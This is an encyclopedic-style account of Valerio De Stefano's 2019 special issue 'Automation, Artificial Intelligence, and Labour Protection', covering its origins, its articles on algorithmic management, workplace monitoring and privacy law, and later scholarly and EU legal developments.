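# Valerio De Stefano's special issue "Automation, Artificial Intelligence, and Labour Protection" (2019)

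## The special issue, its origin and the debate it entered

"Automation, Artificial Intelligence, and Labour Protection" is a special issue of the *Comparative Labor Law & Policy Journal* (volume 41, number 1, dated 2019). Valerio De Stefano, a labour lawyer, edited it and wrote the introduction. The eleven articles that follow, by lawyers, economists and other social scientists, cover how software and robots affect people who still have jobs, as well as how many jobs will be left.

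In 2019 De Stefano was a research professor of labour law at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, where he worked from October 2017 to December 2021, according to Osgoode Hall Law School's *De Stefano, Valerio*. Before that he spent three years as an officer of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. He had already guest-edited the journal's 2016 issue on the "gig economy", the market for short jobs that workers find through apps such as Uber.

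Benjamin Aaron of the University of California, Los Angeles, founded the journal in 1976 as the *Comparative Labor Law Journal*. It moved to the University of Pennsylvania and then, in 1997, to the University of Illinois, where it was renamed the *Comparative Labor Law & Policy Journal* under the editors Matthew Finkin and Sanford Jacoby, according to the journal's own history. Finkin also wrote for the 2019 issue. De Stefano now runs the journal with Sara Slinn at Osgoode Hall, York University's law school in Toronto, which took it over in 2024. York University's *Osgoode Hall Law School to lead world-renowned labour law journal* (2025) lists artificial intelligence and workplace privacy among the subjects of upcoming special issues.

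### A debate about the number of jobs

In 2013 two Oxford scholars, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated that 47% of US jobs were at risk of automation. Together with machine-learning researchers, they judged whether computer-controlled equipment could do the whole job in each of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model on those judgments and used it to score 702 occupations. The 47% is the share of US employment in occupations to which the model gave a probability of automation above 0.7. It reflects what machines might become able to do, perhaps within a decade or two, and Frey and Osborne did not try to forecast how many people would lose their work.

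Much of that caution did not reach the public. In *Protecting Workers in the Digital Age*, one of the issue's eleven articles, ILO economist Janine Berg (2019) describes a "deluge" of press articles and books about a coming jobs apocalypse. According to Berg, some researchers replied that machines take over tasks rather than whole jobs, so a job can change a good deal without disappearing, while others pointed to an "automation paradox" in which each attempt to remove human labour creates new tasks for humans.

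These replies made the forecast less alarming, but most of them still concerned the number of jobs. De Stefano thought the number mattered, but he complained that few people asked what the remaining jobs would be like. *Negotiating the algorithm* (De Stefano, 2018) sets out this complaint at length. It opens with a *New Yorker* cover of October 2017 on which robots in the street hand coins to a human beggar. The cover depicted mass unemployment, although the article inside dealt extensively with people who keep their jobs and work alongside machines. In De Stefano's view, policymakers also overlooked working conditions. The employment discussion in a 2016 draft European Parliament report on smart robots covered jobs created and displaced, but not the working conditions of people who would share a workplace with the robots.

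Technology can change working conditions without changing the number of jobs. A retailer might, for example, buy software that matches staff numbers to the customers it expects each hour. It may not dismiss anyone, but its staff's hours and pay would then change from week to week. De Stefano cites research on retail workers by Joan Williams and colleagues, who found that such software can also be bad for the business because it doesn't account for the hidden costs of unstable schedules.

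De Stefano attributes the neglect to techno-determinism, the belief that technology shapes work by itself and that law can do little about it. He disputes two assumptions. The first is that people who keep their jobs will be better off because machines will absorb the dull and dangerous tasks. De Stefano grants that machines will absorb some of them, but the same technology lets managers watch and direct workers far more closely. The second is that any legal limit on workplace technology would hold back innovation and cost the economy money. He replies that many countries already regulate mass dismissals and monitoring devices, and that nobody has proved that these rules do economic harm. He adds that countries or firms where unions and employers manage job losses together tend to have high productivity and innovation. This last point is weaker than the others because it is a correlation,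 and productive employers may simply find it easier to consult their staff.

The press and the forecasters largely neglected the quality of work, but some legal scholars had already addressed it. Estlund, in *What Should We Do After Work?*, does start from job loss, and asks how to reform employment law when nobody knows how many jobs automation will destroy. But De Stefano's account of workplace monitoring draws heavily on earlier legal studies by Matthew Bodie, Miriam Cherry, Ifeoma Ajunwa and others. And in July 2019, while the special issue was still in preparation, Rogers (2019) made a closely related case about the United States in *Beyond Automation*, arguing that automation was no major threat to workers in the near future, but that existing labour law let companies use information technology to gain outsized power over them. The special issue added a collection that brought together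 lawyers from several countries, economists and historians, with the ILO involved from the start.

### Three terms

Algorithmic management is the use of software to hire, direct, assess, discipline or dismiss workers, wholly or in part. De Stefano's most frequent example is an Amazon warehouse. The company stores goods in what looks like random order, so workers cannot learn where things are and depend on a handheld or wearable scanner to find the next item. The scanner also sets how many seconds they have to reach it, and the system counts how many items they handle in an hour. In *Algorithmic Bosses and How to Tame Them*, De Stefano (2020) adds that workers who fall below the target can be warned or dismissed without a supervisor taking part in the decision. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, an Oxford law professor who also wrote for the issue, calls this "the automation of management itself" in the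 University of Oxford's *The algorithmic boss*.

People analytics is personnel management based on large-scale data about workers and their performance. It assumes that managers' hunches are unreliable and that data should replace them. In an office, for example, software might log when people send emails, how many chat messages they write and how long their meetings last, and then work out which teams cooperate well. Humanyze, which supplies such software, says that it collects no names or message content. Other products go further. De Stefano retells a case from the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, in which the company Cataphora sold a system in 2008 that searched corporate emails and messages for the staff who generated ideas. When the recession came, personnel managers began their layoffs with the people who had scored badly. O'Neil objected that the scores rested on limited data and could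 easily be wrong.

De Stefano does not treat all of this as harmful. Wearable sensors can help prevent accidents, and a worker may be glad of an accurate record if something goes wrong and a manager looks for someone to blame. But he denies that the numbers are neutral. If a firm trains software on biased past hiring decisions, the software will probably repeat the bias. Removing gender from the data may not help much, since the software can pick up on career breaks instead.

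A collective agreement is a contract on working conditions between one or more employers and workers' representatives. A supermarket chain and a union might sign one that sets hourly pay and how many days' notice staff must get of their shifts. De Stefano proposes extending such contracts to software, which he calls "negotiating the algorithm". In the warehouse, the union and the company would then bargain over what the scanner records, who may see the records, and whether a low count can lead to punishment.

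### From blog post to journal issue

The phrase "negotiating the algorithm" is older than the special issue, and De Stefano used it as a title three times. The first was for a blog post of 7 December 2017 on a site of the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer (De Stefano, 2017). He was responding to news that a British tribunal had confirmed that Uber drivers were "workers" in the legal sense, and that food couriers in Brussels and Brighton and Amazon warehouse staff in Italy and Germany had gone on strike. He argued that these services look automatic to the customer, while people do hard physical work behind them under the direction of digital tools. He called this "20th century Taylorism reloaded", after the time-and-motion management of early factories. In the post he already demanded that humans oversee, and remain responsible for, any software-suggested measure against a worker.

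The second use was the May 2018 paper, which the ILO published as Employment Working Paper No. 246. De Stefano also posted it on SSRN, an online archive for research papers, and revised it there in June 2019. The revised paper became his article in the special issue, *Negotiating the algorithm* (De Stefano, 2019, pp. 15–46). The article is mainly a legal argument about the powers that an employment contract gives the employer.

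At the end of February 2019, the contributors met for a workshop at the ILO, organised by its Employment Policy Department and KU Leuven's Institute for Labour Law. ILO staff and people from its constituents (governments, employers' associations and unions) also took part. *Machines aren't only coming for your job, but for much more* (De Stefano, 2019) publicly announced the issue on 7 March, listing the contributors and their subjects and giving the publication date as "later this year". In early summer Antonio Aloisi, one of the contributors, sent the introduction to an Italian mailing list with links to three draft articles. In *Automation, Artificial Intelligence, and Labour Protection*, Aloisi still describes the issue as forthcoming.

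Publication took longer than planned. The issue is dated 2019, but De Stefano announced its publication on 10 July 2020. The Italian labour-studies association ADAPT added one of the articles, Aloisi and Gramano (2019), to its listings on 27 July. Most of the writing therefore seems to predate the Covid-19 pandemic, although the issue came out during it.

The same eleven articles appear under two titles. De Stefano and his contributors call the issue "Automation, Artificial Intelligence, and Labour Protection", but the publisher's contents page for Volume 41 of the *Comparative Labor Law & Policy Journal* lists it as "Automation, Artificial Intelligence & Labor Law".

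### The introduction and the articles

In *Introduction* (pp. 3–14), De Stefano (2019) makes two claims on behalf of the whole group. The first is that new technologies and the management practices that come with them not only displace jobs but also "profoundly affect the quality of work". The second is that these effects depend on policy and are not the natural result of technical progress, so governments can change them. Aloisi, summarising the introduction for the mailing list, adds that failing to make policy is also a choice. De Stefano goes on to call for regulation, and the articles test how well existing rules hold up and propose new ones.

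The second claim matters more for the rest of the issue, because a legal reform is worth proposing only if law can make a difference. It is also harder to establish. A researcher can show that monitoring harms workers by studying a workplace, but showing that policy decides the outcome would ideally involve comparing the same technology under different rules, which few of the articles set out to do. The claim has still lasted. The ILO's *AI and decent work* (2026), the programme note for a panel discussion that included Berg, says in almost the same terms that the outcomes "are not predetermined" and will depend on governance, institutions and talks between employers and unions.

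The articles appear in this order:

| Author | Question | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| De Stefano | How should law limit the employer's power when software manages workers? | Legal argument |
| Phoebe Moore | What do AI and surveillance at work mean for workers' safety and health? | Review of workplace technologies |
| Berg | Does technology end work, or make it less secure? | Labour-market research |
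| Aloisi and Gramano | How far do European rules restrain digital monitoring? | Legal analysis |
| Adams-Prassl | Why do firms automate management, and who answers for the decisions? | Legal and economic analysis |
| Frank Hendrickx | Can privacy law cope with big data and AI at work? | Legal analysis |
| Ilaria Armaroli and Emanuele Dagnino | Can unions bargain over the processing of workers' data? | National case study, with comparisons |
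| Miriam Cherry | What can the automation debate of the 1960s teach? | Historical research |
| Matthew Finkin | How did earlier generations see technology and jobs? | Historical research |
| David Kucera and Fernanda Bárcia de Mattos | Will automation cut jobs and bring factories back to rich countries? | Case studies of clothing and electronics |
| Uma Rani and Parminder Jeet Singh | What do digital platforms do to workers in developing economies? | Research on platforms and data |

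The list differs a little from the one De Stefano announced in March 2019. The economist Abi Adams was to write with Jeremias Prassl, but he is the sole author of *What if your boss was an algorithm?* (Adams-Prassl, 2019), published under his later surname. The larger change is that the issue doesn't include the sociologist Antonio Casilli's planned article, which was about the paid and unpaid digital work that people do to build and improve AI systems, and what policy could do for them. No other title on the contents page is specifically about that work, so the issue has much more on people managed by AI than on those who make it function.

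## Legal arguments about the employer's power, and how scholars responded

De Stefano's own article rests on the argument that employment law, which most people think of as protection for workers, also gives employers their authority. He makes this argument in the 2018 working paper that he later revised into the article. Lawyers call these legally backed powers managerial prerogatives, and he lists three: giving orders, monitoring how workers carry them out, and punishing disobedience or poor work.

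### Three powers and where they came from

In many countries these powers also determine who counts as an employee. The Italian Civil Code calls employees "subordinate workers". France's highest civil court looks for a "link of subordination", meaning work under someone who can give orders, supervise and penalise. Common-law courts apply a similar test of control. A worker therefore usually must be under someone's authority to get the law's full protection.

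De Stefano borrows the economist Ronald Coase's explanation of why firms want this arrangement. A café owner who orders a cake from a freelance baker has to find the baker, agree on a price, and renegotiate if the plan changes. The owner can tell an employed baker to make bread instead. The employed baker consented to this when she took the job, so the owner doesn't need her consent again for each lawful and reasonable order.

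De Stefano accepts that employers have this authority partly because they own the equipment and workers need the wages, but he also traces it to old criminal statutes. Under Britain's nineteenth-century Master and Servant Acts and earlier laws, courts could cut workers' wages or imprison them for "misdemeanour, miscarriage or ill behaviour", and refusing to work was an offence. Colonial governments passed similar laws. Following the British labour lawyers Simon Deakin and Gillian Morris, De Stefano argues that the duties of obedience and fidelity remained after the criminal penalties ended, because courts came to treat them as implied terms of employment contracts.

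This history supports his view that lawmakers can limit the employer's power, since they helped to create it. It doesn't show how much of that power today comes from law and how much from the worker's need for a wage.

Technology extends all three powers. De Stefano describes a Crossover product for monitoring people who work from home. It records keyboard activity, takes screenshots and webcam photos, and turns them into a timecard every ten minutes. A manager always had the right to check on such workers, but could never have checked this often. The paternalistic attitude behind such products can be very old. The head of one monitoring company compared watching employees to checking on a teenager who comes home late. In 1884 the Tennessee Supreme Court did not object to an employer telling staff where to shop, because a father could tell his children the same.

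Weak dismissal law makes the problem worse. Under the American rule of employment at will, an employer can fire someone for almost any reason or for none. If medical insurance claims suggest that a worker hopes to become pregnant and her employer then dismisses her without explanation, she will struggle to prove discrimination. Temporary workers also have reason to put up with monitoring, because the employer can decline to renew their contracts.

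### Basic income and robots' rights

Many technology entrepreneurs have proposed a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, as a response to mass unemployment. De Stefano worries that some people could conclude that this income would make much of employment law unnecessary, if they think the law's purpose is to prop up the incomes of people with little bargaining power.

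De Stefano replies that employment law does more than protect income. If a call-centre worker receives a basic income and keeps her job, her manager can still set her hours, record her calls and discipline her for a long break. Rules on working time, privacy and discrimination limit how the manager uses those powers, which a monthly payment can't do. He calls this protection "on the job", as opposed to "on the market".

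I think he is right about legal authority, but less so about power in practice.

The call-centre worker could now afford to quit, and a manager who knows this may treat her better. Zoe Adams, a Cambridge labour lawyer, similarly argues in *Algorithmic Management* (2024) that generous social security and public services would undercut "some, although not all" of employers' power. The two views are compatible, because a basic income could make workers less afraid of their employer and still leave a need for rules on what the employer may do to those who stay.

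The working paper also opposes legal personality for robots. Legal personality is the status that lets a company own property, sign contracts and owe debts in its own name. The 2016 draft European Parliament report suggested making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", and in 2017 Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to a humanoid robot called Sophia. De Stefano's most practical objection is that owners could use a robot's legal personality to escape liability, as people already misuse companies to avoid debts and duties. If a robot injured a warehouse worker, the owner might say that the robot was responsible, and the worker could get no compensation.

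De Stefano also fears that giving robots a legal status similar to workers' could harm workers' dignity. Robots share a physical space with people who already have to follow orders, and such a law might encourage managers to see those people as "mere cogs". This argument is more speculative, because he cites a report that automation increases feelings of alienation but no evidence that a robot's legal status would add to them.

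### Human review and bargaining

De Stefano takes his main remedy, "human-in-command", from a 2017 opinion of the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body. The principle is that people keep control of machines. As De Stefano applies it to work, if software recommends a faster pace or a disciplinary measure, a person must review the recommendation before anyone acts on it. Workers must know the criteria by which software assesses them. A self-learning system may propose new criteria, but a human must decide whether to adopt them, and the change should be open to negotiation. Reviewers remain legally accountable together with their organisation, and neither can avoid liability by blaming the machine.

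Legislation would set the general framework, and collective agreements would fill in the details for each industry or workplace. De Stefano relies on bargaining because agreements can adapt to new technology, and because employers direct the workforce as a group, so workers need to respond as a group. An agreement could settle who owns the data that a firm collects from its staff, or even give some of the data to an independent body.

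He points out that more than 60 countries already require employers to inform and consult workers' representatives about collective redundancies. Consulting them earlier, while a firm is still considering the technology, would extend a familiar practice. He concedes that redundancy rules soften job losses but don't necessarily prevent them, and that managers and unions would need a lot of training to bargain over software.

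### Adams-Prassl on control and responsibility

Adams-Prassl approaches the employer's power through economics. Employers have never known exactly how hard each person works, and finding out used to be expensive. He sees this expense as one reason Taylorism failed. With sensors and software, monitoring an extra worker costs very little. A company can write a program in California and use it to watch and sanction people all over the world.

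Some monitoring can help workers. Adams-Prassl quotes the economist Abi Adams on Bank of America, which found that staff were more productive when they took breaks together. After the bank allowed this everywhere, performance rose by 23% and stress in workers' voices fell by 19%. But cheap monitoring also concentrates control with the employer, who can use it without giving orders. When an Uber driver tried to log off, the app might show her a message that demand was high and that she could make more money by staying. Adams-Prassl wants the legal idea of control to cover this kind of pressure, because a court that looks only for direct instructions could miss it.

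His clearest example of automated discipline is an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore, where a worker alleged that the company had dismissed people in retaliation for union activity. Amazon answered that an algorithm had identified low productivity, and that local managers had no input into the system and didn't understand its details. According to the legal documents, two final written warnings, or six written warnings of any kind within a rolling twelve months, automatically triggered a termination notice.

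Suppose a worker gets her first warning in January and her fifth in October. A sixth in December would trigger the notice. If it came the following February instead, the January warning would have expired, and she would keep her job unless two of the remaining five were final warnings. No manager has to decide whether she was ill in October or whether the target was reasonable.

Adams-Prassl argues that automation of this kind also blurs responsibility. Employers have long tried to hide their control, for instance by labelling employees as self-employed or by hiring them through a subsidiary. Because those are legal devices, judges can undo them with legal doctrines, such as the rule that the facts of a working relationship matter more than the label. Machine learning hides control differently, because the system keeps changing the factors it considers, and a few days after a dismissal nobody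 may be able to reconstruct the reason. The worker may not know whether to blame the employer, the software's designers or whoever supplied faulty training data. Adams-Prassl therefore calls the problem "as much a technical challenge as it is a legal one".

The Amazon case supports only part of this argument. It shows a firm automating discipline, but the termination rule is simple counting that anyone can explain. Any obscurity lay in how the system measured productivity and set the target. The local managers' ignorance resulted from how Amazon organised the work, which it could have changed.

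### Does human accountability solve the problem?

De Stefano's rule deals well with the question of whom to sue. If humans and their organisation always remain accountable, the dismissed worker can sue the employer, whoever wrote the software. The employer can then try to recover the money from the supplier, and neither claim requires a court to understand the system.

The rule is less helpful for showing that the employer did something wrong. Adams-Prassl imagines software that dismisses people who like sugary drinks because that preference correlates with developing a disability in old age. Discrimination law protects disability but not a taste for sugary drinks. A worker could name the right defendant and still lose because she couldn't show why the software selected her.

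Existing doctrine may offer no way to explain an opaque system, as Adams-Prassl says, but lawmakers could still stop employers from relying on one by making them prove a lawful reason for each dismissal. An employer who couldn't explain the software's decision would then lose the case. De Stefano doesn't spell out such a rule, but he demands known criteria and human approval of every change, which would also keep many self-adjusting systems out of personnel decisions.

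Human review adds little protection if the reviewer always agrees with the software. In a December 2025 speech, published as *Labour Law, Technology, and the Attack on the Rules-Based-Order*, De Stefano said that very few managers would ignore an expensive system's instruction to fire someone. Making the reviewer personally liable could also be unfair if, as in Baltimore, the company never explained the system to local managers. The organisation's own liability is therefore the more useful part of the rule.

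### How other scholars responded

By July 2026, the SSRN page for De Stefano's paper showed 7,653 downloads and 21,426 abstract views. In February 2026, the economics index RePEc listed eight works that cite the 2018 working paper, including one that De Stefano wrote with Aloisi and one by Phoebe Moore, another contributor to the issue. That count excludes citations of the journal article.

Collins and Atkinson (2023) draw directly on the issue in *Worker voice and algorithmic management in post-Brexit Britain*. They cite Adams-Prassl for the point that firms are now automating management as well as production, and De Stefano for the view that workers need a say in how firms use these tools. They also adopt De Stefano's phrase "negotiating the algorithm", but warn that the term "algorithmic management" can mislead, because human managers sometimes rely on algorithms too, such as when choosing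 whom to make redundant. Their article appeared in a special issue of the European journal *Transfer*, and De Stefano co-wrote its introduction. The introduction concludes that individual legal rights are of limited use unless workers also have a collective voice, which is close to his position in 2018.

The fullest restatement of the argument is Aloisi and De Stefano's book *Your Boss Is an Algorithm* (2022), which argues that digital tools are more likely to replace managerial roles than to cause mass job losses. Its last part includes sections on basic income and "Negotiating the Algorithm". Bernicchia-Freeman (2023) reviewed the book for the *Osgoode Hall Law Journal*, and Killoran and Park (2025) brought it to management scholars with a *Media Review* in *Organization Studies*. Killoran and Park associate management by software with gig-economy platforms, a narrower focus than the original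 argument, which covered warehouses and offices.

Zoe Adams makes the most fundamental criticism, that most writing on algorithmic management neglects the dynamics of capitalism. She cites Adams-Prassl's 2019 article and a 2021 paper by De Stefano and Simon Taes, but not De Stefano's article in the issue. In her account, competition forces firms to cut costs, workers resist, and firms invest in technology that makes resistance harder. An app's gentle suggestions work because the worker can't afford to lose the income. She adds that scholars treat the technology as inevitable and expect too much of law, which protects the employer's property and right to control.

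The charge of inevitability doesn't fit the 2019 articles. Adams-Prassl denies that these trends follow an "inexorable logic", and De Stefano wrote against techno-determinism. De Stefano also agrees with her that law helps to create the employer's power. Her criticism of bargaining is harder to answer, because unions usually negotiate over pay and conditions while owners decide what to invest in. A union might win limits on what a scanner records and still have no say in whether the company builds its warehouses around scanners.

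Neither De Stefano, in his 2025 speech, nor Adams-Prassl, in his latest policy paper, replies to her. But the journal later published a similar view in *New Perspectives on Worker Subordination*, a special issue that De Stefano edited with Sara Slinn and Eric Tucker. Tucker takes a Marxist approach and argues that capitalism keeps reproducing subordination, which limits what protective laws can achieve. In the same issue, De Stefano and Nicola Kountouris return to the roots of employers' authority in public law. Alan Bogg and Cindy Estlund accept that expertise and coordination can justify managers' authority, but they would replace the idea of a "managerial prerogative" with checks and balances. Elena Gramano would widen the concept of subordination to include control over how work is organised, which could help courts deal with the indirect pressure that Adams-Prassl describes. These articles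 develop the theme of the 2019 issue, but their published summaries don't present them as responses to it.

Adams-Prassl's June 2026 policy paper, *Regulating AI at Work*, covers the same subject but does not cite the 2019 issue. He still holds that responsibility spreads into the "AI supply chain", for example to outside companies that screen job applicants and sometimes attach someone else's criminal record to an applicant. But he now proposes specific legal duties in response. His eight proposals include a ban on automated dismissal, with meaningful human involvement in every termination, and a right to accurate decisions. Under that right, a worker could demand written reasons, contest them before a competent person, and have a mistaken decision corrected. This goes further than De Stefano's general rule of accountability because it specifies what the employer must be able to explain.

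De Stefano asks for stronger collective rights than Adams-Prassl does. Adams-Prassl would require employers to inform and consult workers' representatives. In countries that already have stronger rights, such as codetermination (joint decision-making), he would extend those rights to algorithmic management. In his 2025 speech, De Stefano called for extending both codetermination and collective bargaining to automated monitoring and decisions. He noted that employers in many European countries must consult the works council (the elected body that represents staff) or get its agreement before installing cameras, but can often introduce far more intrusive software without doing either. He also rejected the idea that technology takes such matters out of bargaining, since it is "the employer deciding through technology".

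## Evidence on workplace monitoring, privacy law and union bargaining

De Stefano's call to bargain over algorithms matters more if monitoring does workers substantial harm and privacy law does not already restrain employers. Moore's article covers the harm, while the articles by Aloisi and Gramano, Hendrickx, and Armaroli and Dagnino cover the law and what unions have bargained for.

### Machine intelligence and workers' health

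Moore (2019), in *The mirror for (artificial) intelligence*, asks what people mean when they call a machine intelligent. According to the abstract, AI researchers have hardly debated the concept, although they emphasise certain aspects of consciousness and human-like behaviour, which machines then help to make the normal standard of intelligence. She describes machines' behaviour at work as assistive, prescriptive, descriptive, collaborative, predictive and affective (concerned with emotion), with examples from personnel management, robotics and gig work.

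In practice, a call centre might buy software that rates how friendly its staff sound. Managers could come to treat the rating as the definition of good service, even though it leaves out whether the caller's problem was solved. In *Capitalism's mirror stage*, Moore (2020) therefore asks readers to consider the criteria firms use to evaluate human work.

Moore deals with health and safety in more detail in *OSH and the Future of Work* (2019), a companion paper for the EU's agency for safety and health at work, EU-OSHA. One of its examples is HireVue, a product that films job interviews and uses AI to judge what candidates say and how they look while saying it. More than 600 companies used it. It is meant to remove individual interviewers' prejudices, but it can repeat old biases by giving higher scores to facial expressions like those of the people earlier managers preferred.

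The main risks Moore describes for people who already have a job are stress and overwork. Workers who know that their data may decide the next layoffs can feel pressure to work too hard, and those who can't see the data can't check whether a decision was fair. An official who liaises with employees for a German safety commission told her that works councils often don't know what such systems can do. Like De Stefano, she expects robots to take over some dangerous work, and she adds that workers could use their own data to improve. She thinks harm depends on how a firm introduces the technology.

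Moore based the paper on existing literature and interviews with experts. She explains how monitoring could make people ill, but doesn't measure how often this happens or compare similar workplaces with and without the software. EU-OSHA's *Artificial intelligence for worker management*, a later policy brief, lists similar dangers, including loss of control over one's job, and again lists opportunities too, such as better monitoring of risks.

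### What an employer must do before monitoring

The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, requires a legal basis for every use of personal data. Consent is one such basis, but it has to be free, and people who need their wages can rarely refuse their employer safely. A temporary worker asked to wear a location-tracking wristband, for example, will probably agree. European data protection authorities therefore regard workers' consent as unreliable in most cases. Consent is also a poor basis for employers, because a worker can withdraw it at any time.

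Instead of asking for consent, employers can rely on the needs of the employment contract or on a legitimate business interest, but they must then show that they need the data for that purpose.

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg set out more detailed tests in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). A Romanian company had banned private use of its computers. In 2007 it recorded a sales engineer's Yahoo Messenger conversations for about a week. When he denied any private use, it confronted him with a transcript that included messages to his brother and his fiancée, and then dismissed him. The Romanian courts upheld the dismissal. The Strasbourg court held, by eleven votes to six, that they had failed to protect his private life and correspondence. It said that national courts should ask:

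- whether the employer told the worker clearly, and in advance, that it might monitor communications and how;
- how far the monitoring went, including how long it lasted, how many people saw the results and whether anyone read the messages themselves;
- whether the employer had legitimate reasons, which must be weightier if it reads the content;
- whether a less intrusive method would have worked;
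- what happened to the worker as a result, and whether the employer used the results for its stated aim;
- whether the worker had adequate safeguards, above all that the employer could not read the content without prior notice.

These questions apply to productivity software as well as chat messages. But a court asks them only after a worker sues, which usually happens after the dismissal.

National laws can bring in workers' representatives earlier. In *Artificial Intelligence is watching you at work*, Aloisi and Gramano (2019) compare France, Germany and Italy. They explain in the abstract that older rules are under strain because devices from badges to exoskeletons now collect data constantly, and employers can combine the data and use them for many purposes. They call this a "genetic variation" of the employer's powers to organise, monitor and discipline. They also report common elements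 and loopholes in the three systems, some of which can be inferred from the laws themselves.

German employers need the works council's agreement before they introduce technology that monitors behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. This is a strong right, but many workplaces have no works council. French employers must inform each worker and consult the elected staff committee, which can object but has no veto. Any monitoring must also be justified and proportionate.

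Article 4 of Italy's Workers' Statute allows equipment that can monitor workers remotely only for organisational or production needs, safety, or the protection of company property. The employer also needs a union agreement or, failing that, permission from the labour inspectorate. Neither is necessary for tools that workers use to do their jobs. This exception is hard to apply to a warehouse scanner, which is both a work tool and a monitoring device.

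EU law also gives workers' representatives a general right to be informed and consulted about substantial changes to how work is organised. Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, considers new monitoring devices to be such a change, but adds that this is seldom explicit in national laws.

Even a works council with strong rights may struggle to find out how a system reaches its results. Writing about people analytics, Aloisi and Gramano call such systems a "black box" that most workers do not understand, but they insist that the systems still "reflect managerial choices". They are therefore less inclined than Adams-Prassl to think that automation makes it unclear who is responsible.

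Article 88 of the GDPR lets member states set more specific rules on workers' data through laws or collective agreements, including agreements within a single firm, as the German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung explains. A company and its works council could, for example, agree to delete location data after a week. But they can't agree to less protection than the GDPR gives. In December 2024 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed this in a German case about personnel software, in which the employer had relied on a works agreement to justify transferring staff data.

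### Hendrickx and the limits of individual rights

Hendrickx summarises his article in a 2019 blog post, Wolters Kluwer's *Privacy 4.0 at work*. He divides the history of workers' privacy into four stages, each of which adds to the one before:

| Stage | What prompted it | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy 1.0 | The clash between a right "to be let alone" and the employer's authority | A right to privacy at work as well as at home |
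| Privacy 2.0 | Computerised records, from the 1980s | Data protection rules, of which the GDPR is the current European version |
| Privacy 3.0 | The internet, GPS and electronic badges | Attention to fairness and to the employer's advantage in information |
| Privacy 4.0 | AI, algorithmic decisions and robots | Human intervention and a human-in-command approach |

Hendrickx doubts that the GDPR is enough for the fourth stage. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. One exception covers decisions necessary for a contract, including an employment contract, so a firm that receives tens of thousands of applications might argue that it has to let software reject most of them. Article 21 lets people object to profiling, but not where the employer relies on the contract to justify it.

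When an employer relies on the contract exception, the worker can still demand human intervention, give her own view and contest the decision. Hendrickx doubts that this will work well in practice. He proposes giving unions the same rights, so that a dismissed worker wouldn't have to challenge the system alone.

The word "solely" in Article 22 creates a further gap, because a manager's routine approval of the software's suggestions may be enough to avoid the rule. The Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, when it held that automatically producing a credit score can itself count as the decision if a bank relies heavily on the score when it refuses a loan. The same reasoning might apply to a productivity score that managers always follow, although the case was not about employment. *Do Androids Dream of Information and Consultation*, a 2026 article that draws on a study of fifteen European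 countries, uses the court's recent decisions to propose ways of introducing algorithmic management that respect workers' rights.

Hendrickx also suggests that the right to privacy could grow into a right to human contact and a more humane workplace. He draws on *Niemietz v. Germany* (1992), in which the European Court of Human Rights observed that most people have their best chance of forming relationships with others at work. This would be a big step, because the court was deciding whether private life could include professional activities and didn't consider whether an employer must keep human colleagues or managers.

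### Later EU law

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, classes as "high-risk" most software used to recruit, promote or dismiss people, monitor their performance, or allocate tasks based on their behaviour or traits. Employers must assign competent people to oversee these systems, and must tell workers and their representatives before using them. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

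The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Peruzzi (2025), in *Governare l'IA nei luoghi di lavoro*, expected a significant postponement. Employers' duties in December 2026 depend on the outcome of that proposal. Wolters Kluwer's *Everywhere at Once* criticises the package for its lack of protection for workers, who can't control where their data go.

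The Platform Work Directive applies to companies such as ride-hailing and food-delivery apps, but not to warehouse and office staff at ordinary companies. It forbids platforms to process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account, and the worker can demand written reasons. Workers' representatives can bring in an expert, at the company's expense if it has more than 250 workers in the country. Governments had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law, so a courier's rights now depend partly on whether her country met the deadline.

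Both laws require human oversight, which De Stefano had called for. But the GDPR already included a version of this requirement, so its presence in the two laws isn't evidence that the special issue influenced them. The documented influence is on scholarship. For example, the index that lists Moore's paper shows that it was cited in a 2025 article on the AI Act by Didem Özkiziltan and Fabio Landini.

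### What 1,161 Italian agreements contained

Armaroli and Dagnino studied how unions responded to a change in Italian law. Before 2015, employers could not use information from monitoring equipment for purposes other than those the equipment was installed for, so unions bargained mainly over which tools a firm could install and who could see the results. A reform that took effect on 23 September 2015 let employers use the information for any purpose connected with the employment relationship, which gave unions a reason to bargain over those purposes as well.

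*Riforma dell'articolo 4* (Bollettino ADAPT, 2019) reports the main results of a study of 1,161 company agreements in ADAPT's database, signed between the day of the Article 4 reform and the end of 2018. Only 6.6%, or about 77, mentioned or dealt with the data that new technologies produce.

Most of the clauses were defensive, barring employers from using data for discipline, profiling or marketing. A few went further. A 2017 agreement at the technology company Almaviva allowed data on team productivity to be used to plan training. At Partesa, a drinks distributor owned by Heineken, an app in company vehicles recorded how people drove. Under a 2018 agreement, drivers received aggregated results and met in groups to identify the main dangers and suggest safer habits.

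Armaroli and Dagnino prefer the second kind of agreement, arguing that a union which only forbids uses of data misses the chance to use the data to improve working conditions. The Partesa case shows that such an arrangement is possible, but not that it made driving safer. Defensive clauses can also be useful, since drivers may speak more openly about their mistakes if they know the company can't punish them for it.

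The authors compare Italy with Germany, where 70% of the 2017 works agreements in the Hans Böckler Foundation's archive concerned data processing. They point out that German works councils have codetermination rights over technology, which plausibly explains much of the difference, but the two countries' figures aren't equivalent. Unions and sector-level agreements mostly set pay in Germany, so works councils spend more of their effort on subjects such as software. Agreements on technology may also be overrepresented in the archive.

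Similar caution applies to the 6.6%. A collection of agreements is good evidence of what employers and unions were willing to sign, and its clauses can serve as models for others. It is weaker evidence of how common such clauses are nationally, because ADAPT's researchers gather the texts themselves and the result is not a random sample. ADAPT's *XI Rapporto sulla contrattazione collettiva* (2025) reports more than 5,500 agreements, including 427 company agreements from 2024, and the collection had grown to more than 6,000 by June 2026 (ADAPT 2026). Peruzzi still calls all such Italian databases partial.

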